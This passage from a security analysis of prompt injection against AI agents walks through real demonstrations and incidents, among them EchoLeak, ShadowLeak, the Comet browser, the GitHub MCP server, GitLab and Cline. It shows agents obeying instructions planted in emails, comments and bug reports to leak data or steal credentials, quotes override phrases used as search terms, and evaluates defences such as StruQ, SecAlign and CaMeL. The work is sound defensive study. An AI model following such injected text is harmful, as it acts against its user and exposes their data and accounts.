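Reddy and Gujral map each step of the attack to SP 800-53 separately, which is more useful than a single row for the whole threat. They assign SI-10 (input validation) and SI-4 (monitoring) to the incoming email, much as the published mappings do. For the steps where data leaves, they add AC-4 (information flow) and SC-7 (boundary protection), which neither Kressel and colleagues nor Maloyan names for prompt injection. They also treat Copilot's retrieval of the email as a breach of AC-6 (least privilege), which is doubtful because an assistant that answers questions about mail needs to read mail. The problem was that an outsider's message could influence the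 use of internal files, which an information flow control describes better.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips problematic links and images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some contexts. Excluding these messages comes much closer to preventing this class of attack than stripping links, which closes only one route. However, Copilot then ignores mail that may be relevant to the user's question.

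Closing routes may not be enough. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot vulnerability, found in February 2024, in which an emailed injection made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, and about six months later Aim had EchoLeak working. EchoLeak also arrived by email and used the same authority, but it sent the data out by a different route.

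*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. That goes too far, because EchoLeak was a strong demonstration and Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

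### Agents that browse

ShadowLeak, another demonstration from 2025, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the service's own servers, so it might never show up in the user's browser or the company's monitoring software. SC-7 calls for an organisation to monitor its own boundary, which the data didn't cross. OpenAI fixed the reported problem in early August 2025, about two months after receiving the report, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

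A browser agent has even broader authority, because it can act on every site where its user is logged in. Brave, which makes a competing browser, tested Perplexity's browser Comet and published the results in *Agentic Browser Security* (2025). In the demonstration, an attacker hid instructions in a Reddit comment, and the user asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted both as a reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply before the code expired could have taken over the Perplexity account.

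The ordinary controls worked. Browsers enforce a rule that stops a script on one website from reading another, and no script did so. Comet visited the sites in turn, as the user could have done. The login code went only to its owner's mailbox. The attack did exploit a small conventional quirk, using a variant spelling of Perplexity's address to get a fresh login page, but it did not depend on faulty access checks at Reddit or Gmail.

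Brave reported the problem in July 2025, found Perplexity's first fix incomplete, and thought a later one had worked. After publishing, Brave tested again and said Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack. Brave has a commercial interest in a rival's flaws, but the sequence is plausible because a patch that teaches a model to refuse one version of an instruction leaves attackers other versions to try.

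### The GitHub MCP server

GitHub hosts software projects in *repositories*, which can be public or private. Its MCP server, a connector based on the Model Context Protocol, lets an agent read and change repositories on a user's behalf. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, of the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrated an attack on this setup in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025).

The attacker filed a bug report in the user's public repository, which anyone can do. The user then asked the agent to look at the open reports. The injected text in the attacker's report led the agent to read the user's private repositories and put information from them into a proposed change to the public one, where everybody could see it. In the demonstration, the leaked information included the names of private projects and the user's salary.

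The important conventional weakness was the agent's over-broad access token, which covered all the user's repositories, public and private. GitHub correctly accepted it for every request. GitHub offers tokens limited to chosen repositories, and with a token for the public repository alone, the agent could have followed the bug report exactly and still had no private data to publish. The agent's application could also ask the user to approve each tool call, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many users choose to approve everything in advance.

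They found no bug in the server's code for GitHub to patch, and they recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. GitHub later added an optional "lockdown mode", in which the server withholds text in public repositories if its author lacks permission to change the code. This is close to SI-10(5), the enhancement that restricts inputs to trusted sources, and an attacker can't defeat it by rewording the bug report. It also stops an agent from helping with bug reports from the public, which for many projects are most of the bug reports. A narrow token interferes less with useful work, at least for a developer who doesn't need the agent to work across public and private code at once.

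### GitLab's recurring flaws

GitLab, a platform similar to GitHub, has had a series of such flaws. In CVE-2026-96893, injected content could run commands that were attributed to other users. This is worse for an investigator than the mail assistant's incomplete but accurate logs, because the record names the wrong user. Under AU-10, the control on non-repudiation, that record counts as evidence against them.

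The attribution also removes one of the few advantages a company has over this type of attacker. People who can add content to a shared development platform often have accounts there, and the company can restrict or close an attacker's account, but only if it can tell which account is the attacker's.

Other cases at GitLab involve different authority and different damage:

- In CVE-2024-7110, an attacker could use prompt injection to run commands in a victim's *pipeline*, the automated process that builds and tests code, as recorded by AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities.
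- In OSV's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025), hidden prompts in comments on proposed code changes could leak information from confidential issues.
- In OSV's *CVE-2026-15077* (2026), untrusted content in AI-assisted code review could give a user information from projects they had no right to see.
- In OSV's *CVE-2026-18252* (2026), a user with a developer's permissions could run commands in the pipeline because GitLab's Claude agent processed configuration from a source the user controlled.

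The last of these is mostly a conventional flaw, because ordinary code can decide where an agent gets its configuration. CVE-2026-15077 is probably partly conventional too, because an AI feature that can fetch data its requester isn't allowed to see has more authority than it needs for that request.

GitLab fixed these four flaws in separate releases over two years, and each fix closed a route through one feature. The series gives little support to the idea that prompt injection is a bug a vendor can fix once. It isn't a criticism of GitLab in particular, because a vendor that looks for such flaws and publishes them will have a longer record than one that doesn't.

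### Cline, an attack that reached users

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Its maintainers used a language model to sort bug reports on GitHub, which anyone with an account could file. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report's title could make the model run commands, and described the attack in *Clinejection* (2026).

The sorting job had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, which GitHub correctly kept for a separate release job. But both jobs used the same cache, a store of files that speeds up software builds. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the release job to use them, and collect its credentials.

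Khan published the findings on 9 February 2026, and Cline quickly removed the model from its bug reports. It also tried to revoke the exposed credentials but missed one that still worked. On 17 February, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. According to Khan, somebody had found the test version of the attack and used it against Cline itself.

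OpenClaw is not malware, so the damage was smaller than it might have been. Whoever held the token could have installed something much worse.

The incident is a strong example for those who favour ordinary controls. The injection gave the attacker access to a job with few permissions of its own. The rest of the attack relied on a shared cache, a long-lived token and an incomplete clean-up, all of which a competent assessor could have found without any knowledge of language models. Cline later replaced the stored token with short-lived credentials, which protects its releases against many kinds of theft. Taking the model out of bug-report handling removed the risk of prompt injection, but only in that workflow.

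### Injections on the open web

Attackers also plant instructions on public websites and wait for an AI system to read them. In March 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, described cases from its own monitoring data, including the first it had seen of someone using an injection to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

Unlike the other cases, this one needs a second check on the model's verdict, by a person or by software that looks at something the advertiser can't write, such as the account's history. The attacker only wants a favourable verdict on an advertisement, so taking away the model's tools for searching files or sending messages wouldn't stop the attack. A rule on information flow wouldn't stop it either, because no secret leaves the company.

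Unit 42's report opens with a notice not to follow the commands it quotes and not to run text recognition on its images. The notice is presumably for language models, which might otherwise obey the examples.

Google and the security company Forcepoint published similar findings in April. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, mostly static sites such as blogs and forums. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten verified examples, whose aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that programs use to log in to services.

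These are real attempts, but an instruction on a web page is not evidence that any model obeyed it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested whether models obey such instructions and found limited compliance, up to 8 per cent for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance was lower when the models received a version that preserved the page's structure. The study also describes a growing conflict between automated readers and the sites they read, so some of the instructions probably come from site owners who want to keep bots away, not from criminals.

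The searches also miss some attacks. Forcepoint looked for phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions" and "If you are an LLM", which appear in crude attempts but not in the stranger's polite email to the mail assistant. A crawl of public websites doesn't cover email, which is how EchoLeak and ShadowLeak got in. So the field reports show that people are trying, mostly in clumsy ways, but give little evidence of how often a careful attack on one company succeeds.

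### Would ordinary controls have been enough?

| Case | Known victims | Controls that worked as specified | Conventional flaw that helped | What the fix closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | None | File permissions and the list of permitted sites | A permitted service that would fetch any address | Particular routes, with an option to exclude outside messages |
| Comet | None | Separation between websites, and delivery of the login code | A variant spelling of an address, in a minor role | Some versions of the attack |
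| GitHub MCP server | None | Checks on the access token | A token that covered every repository | Text from outsiders in public repositories, if the user turns on lockdown mode |
| GitLab's four other flaws | Not known | Varies | At least one, in how an agent got its configuration | One feature at a time |
| Cline | Users who installed the altered version | Separate credentials for the release job | A shared cache and a token that still worked | The class, for one workflow |

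An advocate of ordinary controls can point to the fourth column. Without the service that fetches any address, the over-broad token and the shared cache, three of the best-known attacks would fail or do far less damage. On this view, prompt injection gets the attention because it is new, even though mistakes that the catalogues already cover cause the damage.

Much of this argument is right. In all three cases, fixing the conventional flaw would have helped however the attacker worded the text, which no filter is guaranteed to do. The argument also supports reading AC-6 to mean that an agent gets permissions for a request rather than for its whole job.

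Two things count against the stronger claim that nothing new is needed. First, Comet and the mail assistant had hardly any conventional flaws to fix. Each site and permission behaved as intended, and the harm came from using them in a sequence the user hadn't asked for. Second, an assessor may notice a flaw only if they already have the attack in mind. A preview service on a list of permitted sites looks harmless unless the assessor considers that an outsider might choose the address the assistant puts in its answer.

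So the cases support ordinary controls on what an agent can reach and where its output can go, but not ordinary controls on input. Microsoft's classifier missed EchoLeak, yet input validation is the only control that appears in all the SP 800-53 mappings.

### OWASP's ranking and its incident data

Five cases chosen because they were well documented can't show how common these attacks are. OWASP tried to find out for the new edition of its Top 10 list for language model applications, released in August 2026. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but for this one OWASP compared practitioners' votes with a record of incidents.

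ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports the figures from OWASP's document. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort the incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. OWASP gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data could otherwise override the practitioners.

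Prompt injection again ranked first in OWASP's top ten LLM risks. OWASP says it would not have made the list on raw incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

It is not obvious how these weights keep prompt injection in first place. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two rankings. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents:

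```
0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5
```

Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes it as the only entry on which the vote and the data fully agree. If it ranked second in both, its average rank would be 2, which would have put it first. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than plain ranks, or limited how far the data could move an entry. ReversingLabs describes the quarter-weight as enough to shift an entry by a tier, which suggests a limit. In either case, prompt injection holds its position because of the vote.

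The "incidents" in the corpus can include flaws that attackers may never have exploited, because a vulnerability database records flaws either way. EchoLeak, for example, has a record there but no known victims. The corpus therefore doesn't show how many prompt injection attacks have succeeded, and a low count in it doesn't mean there were few victims.

### Why the count is low

According to OWASP, public databases contain few successful prompt injection attacks because security teams work so hard to stop them, and this makes the threat look smaller than it is. Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". Some of the field evidence fits this explanation, because many people are planting injections and models mostly ignore them.

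But the idea that defences keep counts low explains attacks better than it explains vulnerability records. When researchers pay more attention to a type of flaw, they usually find and publish more examples. Developers have fought SQL injection for decades, yet OWASP still describes such vulnerabilities as very common. The idea is also hard to test, because a high count would have supported the top ranking too. The evidence is too weak to support Invicti's conclusion that low counts mean the defences are working.

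Another possibility is that the incidents are there but filed under their effects. EchoLeak's official records, for example, describe an information-disclosure vulnerability, so a classifier that had to choose one category could reasonably choose sensitive information disclosure. Reddy and Gujral connect the attack's steps to five entries in OWASP's 2023 list: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and overreliance. In the 2026 edition, the entry on output handling adds software that automatically fetches links, which is how EchoLeak got the data out. The Cline attack could be filed under supply chain risks, and GitLab filed two of its prompt injection flaws as command injection.

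This explanation also has limits. GitLab's descriptions of those two flaws mention prompts, and OWASP's classifiers read more than the label. Sensitive information disclosure also includes cases with no attacker, such as an employee pasting confidential data into a chatbot, so that category can't simply be added to the prompt injection count.

The remaining explanation is that practitioners overrate the threat. Most of the famous cases are demonstrations, the planted instructions on websites are often crude, and the best-documented attack with real victims relied heavily on conventional mistakes. Practitioners have also heard about prompt injection at conferences for years, which could easily inflate their votes. The opposite happened with misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom even though it was near the top in the incident record.

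This view has some merit, especially as a description of harm so far, but it is weaker as a forecast. Even if agents comply with an instruction only a few per cent of the time, an attacker who puts it on a public page can reach thousands of them without extra effort. Agents have also gained tools faster than incident records can accumulate. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that there was enough data to weigh in the decision.

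Filing incidents by effect probably explains more of the gap than the other two explanations, because it is visible in individual records and not only inferred from what the records leave out. Someone could check this by labelling cause and effect separately for the same 6,639 incidents. If prompt injection caused only a small share of the disclosures and harmful actions, the case that it is overrated would be much stronger.

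An assessor doesn't have to settle the question before choosing where to spend money. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, says in OWASP's announcement that this is where expert judgement most clearly matches the incident record. But Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting agents will also limit their ability to find and repair their own security gaps, and that companies should invest in detecting failures quickly instead. Quick detection would have helped Cline's users, but it would not have recovered a contract that had already left the company.

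Limits on what an agent can do are useful even if prompt injection turns out to be rare. Misinformation ranks high in the incident record partly because a model's wrong answer can now trigger an action, such as changing a file or calling another program. For example, a mail assistant that can't send contracts to strangers won't send one because of an injected instruction or by mistake.

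## Marking instructions and data inside the model

Microsoft's classifier missed EchoLeak because it had to recognise an attack from its wording. If a model could reliably separate instruction tokens from data tokens, it wouldn't need to recognise attacks, and input controls such as SI-10(6) could rely on that separation. Researchers have tried to create it in the prompt, in training, and in the way a model represents text. Their methods reduce attacks, but most failed badly against attacks designed specifically to beat them.

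### Defining and measuring separation

A formal definition comes from Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They then add a *probe* x, a small extra task, and run the model twice. With the probe in the instruction, the model should carry it out. With the probe in the data, the model should only process it as text. The separation score is the average difference between the two results:

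```
separation(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )
```

D measures how much two probability distributions differ. A model that joined its two inputs would behave the same way both times and score zero.

Nobody can list every possible output, so the researchers used probes whose answers are easy to recognize. In one test, the model judges the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has carried out the probe. The practical score is the share of probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, counting only those it answers when they are in the instruction.

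On 9,160 such tests, nine models of the time scored between 13 and 73 per cent. GPT-4 scored 21 per cent, and more capable models in a family tended to do worse, perhaps because they could manage both tasks at once. Better prompts raised GPT-4's score to 95 per cent, although GPT-4 had also helped to write the tests. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5 to 95.5 per cent, but it also made them less useful, reducing the share of probes they answered when they were supposed to from 67.8 to 50 per cent.

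Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The definition is still useful but has two limits. The probes are harmless, so the score measures whether a model confuses data with instructions, not whether it resists an attacker. The score also counts any instruction followed from the data as a failure, even if the user would have wanted it followed.

### Spotlighting

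The cheapest method changes only the prompt, so a company can use it with a model it rents. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions developed at Microsoft:

- *Delimiting* puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything in between.
- *Datamarking* puts a symbol between all the words, as in `Please^forward^the^contract`, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
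- *Encoding* converts the text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read but which looks nothing like the system prompt.

The researchers tested these on 1,000 documents containing an injection that told the model to reply with one particular word. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting roughly halved the attack's success rate from about 60 per cent. Datamarking cut it to 3 per cent on summaries, and encoding cut it to zero. But encoding made GPT-3.5 much worse at ordinary tasks, so the researchers recommended it only for the most capable models. They advised against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbols can forge them.

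Hines and colleagues said they didn't clearly understand why spotlighting works. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests a reason. In its tests, the inserted marks worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack's trigger phrases. If so, the marks make the attack harder for the model to read but don't teach it whose words it is reading. According to the paper, the defence will probably work less well in some languages.

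### The instruction hierarchy

Developers can also train a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to an operating system in which every instruction runs "in kernel mode", with full privileges. It proposes that models follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicts between system prompts, user messages and tool outputs, in descending order of privilege. It later used the method in a released model, GPT-4o mini.

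*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary training also teaches new models to trust the system role, even if nobody intends it, because the model nearly always does what the system prompt says in the conversations used as training data. Mislabelling is therefore dangerous, because the model is more likely to obey a stranger's text if the surrounding software puts it under a privileged label. An assessor can check the labelling, though, because ordinary code does it.

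Newer work adds more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models to enforce five levels, with a training penalty that depends on how serious a violation is. It compares the ban on tool output overriding safety rules to "no write up", a rule in the Biba policy, which NIST mentions under AC-3(3).

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) objects that the model's trainer fixes these levels in advance, although the people who build an application know best how far to trust each source. The word "conflict" is also a problem, because the stranger's request for the contract doesn't contradict the user's request for a summary, and the mail assistant can do both. Training therefore has to teach the model that an additional request in an email counts as a conflict too.

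### StruQ and SecAlign

Hines and colleagues compare prompts to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as voices. People made free calls by imitating the tones, until engineers moved the signals to a separate channel. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) try to give a language model two channels by having the application submit a *structured query*, with the prompt and the data as separate inputs.

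Ordinary software puts reserved tokens around the instruction and the data, and removes any imitations of those tokens from the data. It repeats the removal until none are left, since deleting one imitation can create another. The researchers then fine-tune a model on a modified set of examples. More than half are unchanged, including every example that has no data. In the rest, the data contains a second instruction taken from another example, and the training answer responds only to the original instruction.

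With StruQ, attacks written by hand succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on two small open models, which lost almost no usefulness. Attacks that a program optimised for each example succeeded much more often. The strongest worked 58 per cent of the time on Llama, down from 97 per cent without StruQ, and the researchers said StruQ was not yet fully secure.

Two of StruQ's four developers diagnosed the problem and helped to build a second system, described by Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*. StruQ's training rewards the right answer but never shows the model a wrong one. A language model has so many possible outputs that making one more likely hardly affects the others, including the answer the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers to the same injected input x. The good answer y₁ responds to the real instruction and the bad answer y₂ to the injected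 one. The training minimises this quantity:

```
loss = −log σ( β log[ p(y₁|x) / p₀(y₁|x) ]
             − β log[ p(y₂|x) / p₀(y₂|x) ] )
```

Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one. Nobody has to write attacks or judge answers, because the injected instruction and its answer both come from another example in the same dataset.

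The strongest attack tested against SecAlign succeeded 1 per cent of the time on one model and 8 per cent on another, compared with 27 and 45 per cent against StruQ. This was a surprisingly good result, given that the training had used only simple attacks. The team later used an improved version of SecAlign to build Meta SecAlign, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

### ASIDE, a different representation for data

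In an ordinary model, each token has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it in the first layer. The word "forward" has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer its role from the context. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, splitting the list into pairs of numbers and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). Fine-tuning then trains the model to work with both forms.

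The application decides which tokens to rotate, and an attacker can't change that by writing something in the email. Of these methods, this one is the closest to the placeholder in a SQL query. Across six small models, rotation raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over versions that used markers and a prompt, without any training on attacks. On four sets of indirect injections, it lowered the average success rate from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent in the best case and from 45 to 36 per cent in the worst.

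The models still obeyed some injections, even though their internal activity contained the information needed to tell data from instructions. A simple classifier reading that activity could separate the two perfectly from the first layer. When the researchers gave the injected text the embeddings of instructions instead, the models obeyed it almost twice as often, which confirms that the rotation helps. Only the label is guaranteed, though, because the model's response to it depends on fine-tuning and can fail.

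ASIDE also requires the application to know each token's role in advance, and its tests covered only single exchanges. Email is easy to label because an application can always treat it as data. An agent's own notes are harder to label because the agent may have written them after reading a stranger's message.

### When attackers know the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that existed before the defence did. In an *adaptive attack*, the tester knows how the defence works and keeps revising the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out. Three evaluations in 2025 used adaptive attacks.

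In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested existing defences on a wider range of tasks and checked whether defended models kept their general abilities. They found the defences less successful than their developers had reported.

SecAlign had almost completely resisted an earlier automated search for attacks. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked it successfully, assuming complete access to the model and the prompt. Their search used more information about the model's internal workings and could add 25 tokens of text instead of 20. Their success suggests that the earlier near-zero attack success rates partly reflected a weak search. They concede that assuming such complete knowledge is often unrealistic.

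*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test, which covered 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as one of StruQ's developers. For each defence, they chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work. Some of the attacks needed no access to the model's internals, only a program that repeatedly tested a wording and used the result to revise it. The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the program succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and at least one participant succeeded in every case.

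The table compares the earlier and later results. The tests used different tasks and models, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures from Jia and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack success in earlier tests | Attack success in later tests |
|---|---|---|
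| Spotlighting | As low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks | Above 95% (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Instruction hierarchy, in GPT-4o mini | 1% for one simple attack | 68% and 75%, with existing attacks (Jia and colleagues) |
| StruQ | At most 2% for attacks written by hand | Every case tested (Nasr and colleagues) |
| SecAlign | 1% and 8% for the strongest attack tested | 75% and 57% (Pandya and colleagues) |
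| Meta SecAlign | 2% on a fixed set of attacks | 96% (Nasr and colleagues) |

GPT-4o mini didn't even need an adaptive attack, just a wider selection of known ones.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Someone attacking a single company by email gets much less feedback than those attackers did. But if the company uses a commercial mail assistant, the attacker can probably buy the same product and practise on it.

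They also tested four detectors, separate models used to detect injections, much like the one that missed EchoLeak. Attacks got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent of the time. Many of the successful injections looked harmless out of context, so a stricter detector would also have blocked more legitimate text.

### Has any method held?

No method in this family has yet been shown to withstand a determined adaptive attack. ASIDE is not among the defences these three evaluations broke, but its results come from fixed sets of attacks, and spotlighting once looked strong on the same kind of evidence. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, finds that most existing benchmarks are still inadequate for a full evaluation.

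Some commercial models stop most single attempts at prompt injection, but a persistent attacker can still get through. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, against adaptive attacks on coding agents. The attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Damianakis and Psounis describe broad agreement that it is "not solvable, only containable".

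### A tendency with an error rate

A parameterised query can also fail if the database has a bug, but once somebody fixes the bug, the same attack will no longer work. A model trained to ignore instructions in data only tends to do so. Its error rate depends on who is attacking and how hard they try, so a rate measured with last year's attacks may be a poor guide to next year's. If an attack succeeds, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model on that attack, as StruQ did with simple ones, and hope that it learns to resist others.

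Perfect separation would also be a problem, because users often want a model to follow instructions in data. Suppose a support engineer tells an agent, "Do what this ticket asks." The ticket is data, since a customer wrote it, but the engineer has told the agent to act on it. An agent that never followed instructions in data would get an excellent score on the test by Zverev and colleagues, but it couldn't do this task.

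The engineer presumably didn't mean for the agent to do everything in the ticket. If it contains requests to reset the customer's password and to export the list of all customers, the agent should do the first (after the usual checks) and refuse the second. Both requests are in the same ticket, so a rotated embedding would mark them identically. A hierarchy doesn't separate them either, because the engineer, whose instruction outranks the ticket, told the agent to follow it. The agent has to judge how much authority the engineer meant to give the ticket, and an attacker can write the ticket to influence that judgement.

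A model can also mistake data for an instruction when nobody intended an attack. In an example from Zverev and colleagues, a friendly email about a team event asks for a confirmation, and the model sends one although it was told only to summarise. The company might not mind that, but it would probably object if the same mistake led the model to send out a contract.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of these methods can reply that security measures are worth having even though they rarely work perfectly. StruQ stopped nearly all attacks written by hand, which probably covers most of the crude instructions now planted on websites. The optimised attacks used to test SecAlign could take more than half an hour of computing per example. In two public competitions that Damianakis and Psounis examined, only about 2 per cent of the distinct attack texts achieved their goal. A defence that forces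 attackers to spend more time on each target will deter many of them, and failed attempts give the company a chance to notice the attack.

This is a good argument for using the methods. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues say that defences inside the model are useful as one layer among several. The argument that the methods make attacks take more effort is weaker for a product with many users, because an attacker can write one text and send it to all of them. Red Hat considers even one failure in 20 too many for a defence to be reliable. That seems right for an assistant that can send out contracts, but too strict for one that only writes summaries.

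Adding layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors did not solve the problem, since one text can evade all of them. Ordinary code that restricts where files may go can still work after the model has followed an injected instruction. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with such controls outside the model.

An assessor can therefore give a vendor credit for StruQ or ASIDE, but should be careful about which control to credit. A reviewer can confirm from ordinary code that the software always removes reserved markers from the data, or that it labels every email as data. These properties don't satisfy SI-10(6) in the way that a parameterised query does, because hostile text can still change what the model does. The closest match in SP 800-53 is probably AT-2(3), which covers training staff to recognise phishing and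 similar tricks.

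## Enforcing privileges outside the model

A second family of defences starts from the assumption that a stranger's email will sometimes mislead a language model, and uses ordinary code to control what the model can do afterwards. The code doesn't have to recognise an attack because it relies on facts that software can record, such as which tool returned a piece of text.

### One model with tools and one without

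An early design came from the programmer who gave prompt injection its name. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divides an assistant into three parts:

- The *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text.
- The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools.
- The *controller*, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes results between the models.

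When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as `$VAR1`, and then get a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model uses only the variable names to refer to the email and the summary, and never receives the text of either.

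Because one model processes the email and a different one acts, the email can fill a placeholder, much like the value in a parameterised query. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list before passing it to the model that acts.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats it. An attacker might also persuade the user to copy and paste the text into that model.

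### CaMeL: the plan as a program

Another flaw in the pattern is that a stranger can supply a value used in the actions the user chose. Suppose the user says, "Send the supplier contract to the colleague who asked for it this morning." Only the quarantined model can read the mailbox, so it has to find the colleague's address. If the stranger claims in an email to be that colleague writing from a private account, the quarantined model may return the stranger's address. The privileged model then sends the contract there without having read the email.

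Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) pointed out this flaw and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks them against a policy.

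For the original request, "Summarise the new messages", the program could look like this (the function names are illustrative):

```
1  messages = get_new_messages()
2  summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarise these", messages)
3  show_user(summary)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before any software opens the stranger's email.

**Line 1** fetches the mail. The interpreter labels `messages` as coming partly from outside senders and as readable by the user.

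**Line 2** gives the mail to the quarantined model, which may well follow the stranger's instructions and write "Search for the supplier contract and forward it" instead of a summary. The model has no tools, so its output is only text. The interpreter gives `summary` the same labels as `messages` because it derived `summary` from `messages`.

**Line 3** displays the result, which the policy permits because the user may read it.

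The contract stays where it is because the program has no code that searches for files or sends mail, and the stranger cannot add any. A summary could still leak other people's messages through the web address of an image, as in EchoLeak, so the company should treat displaying links and images as a form of sending. Willison's 2023 post warned against letting such an assistant produce outbound links or images nearly two years before researchers built EchoLeak.

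The request to send the contract to a colleague needs a longer program:

```
1  messages = get_new_messages()
2  address = query_quarantined_llm(
       "Find the address of the colleague who wants the contract",
       messages, output_schema=EmailStr)
3  contract = find_file("supplier contract")
4  send_email(recipient=address, attachment=contract)
```

Line 2 requires the answer to have the form of an email address. This keeps out sentences but not the stranger's address, which is perfectly well formed. By line 4, the interpreter has these labels:

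| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `messages` | Colleagues and outside senders | The user |
| `address` | The same, because it comes from `messages` | The user |
| `contract` | The company's file store | Company staff |

The policy for `send_email` might allow a message to go out without asking the user only if the recipient is on a list of known addresses. The interpreter would then send a message to the colleague's usual address, but would stop and ask the user before sending one to the stranger's address, however the email was worded.

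With CaMeL, the mail assistant has separate lines of code to which a programmer can attach the right authority, as Hardy's compiler did and an ordinary agent does not. The interpreter can track that the request to send the contract came from the user and that the destination came from someone else's email.

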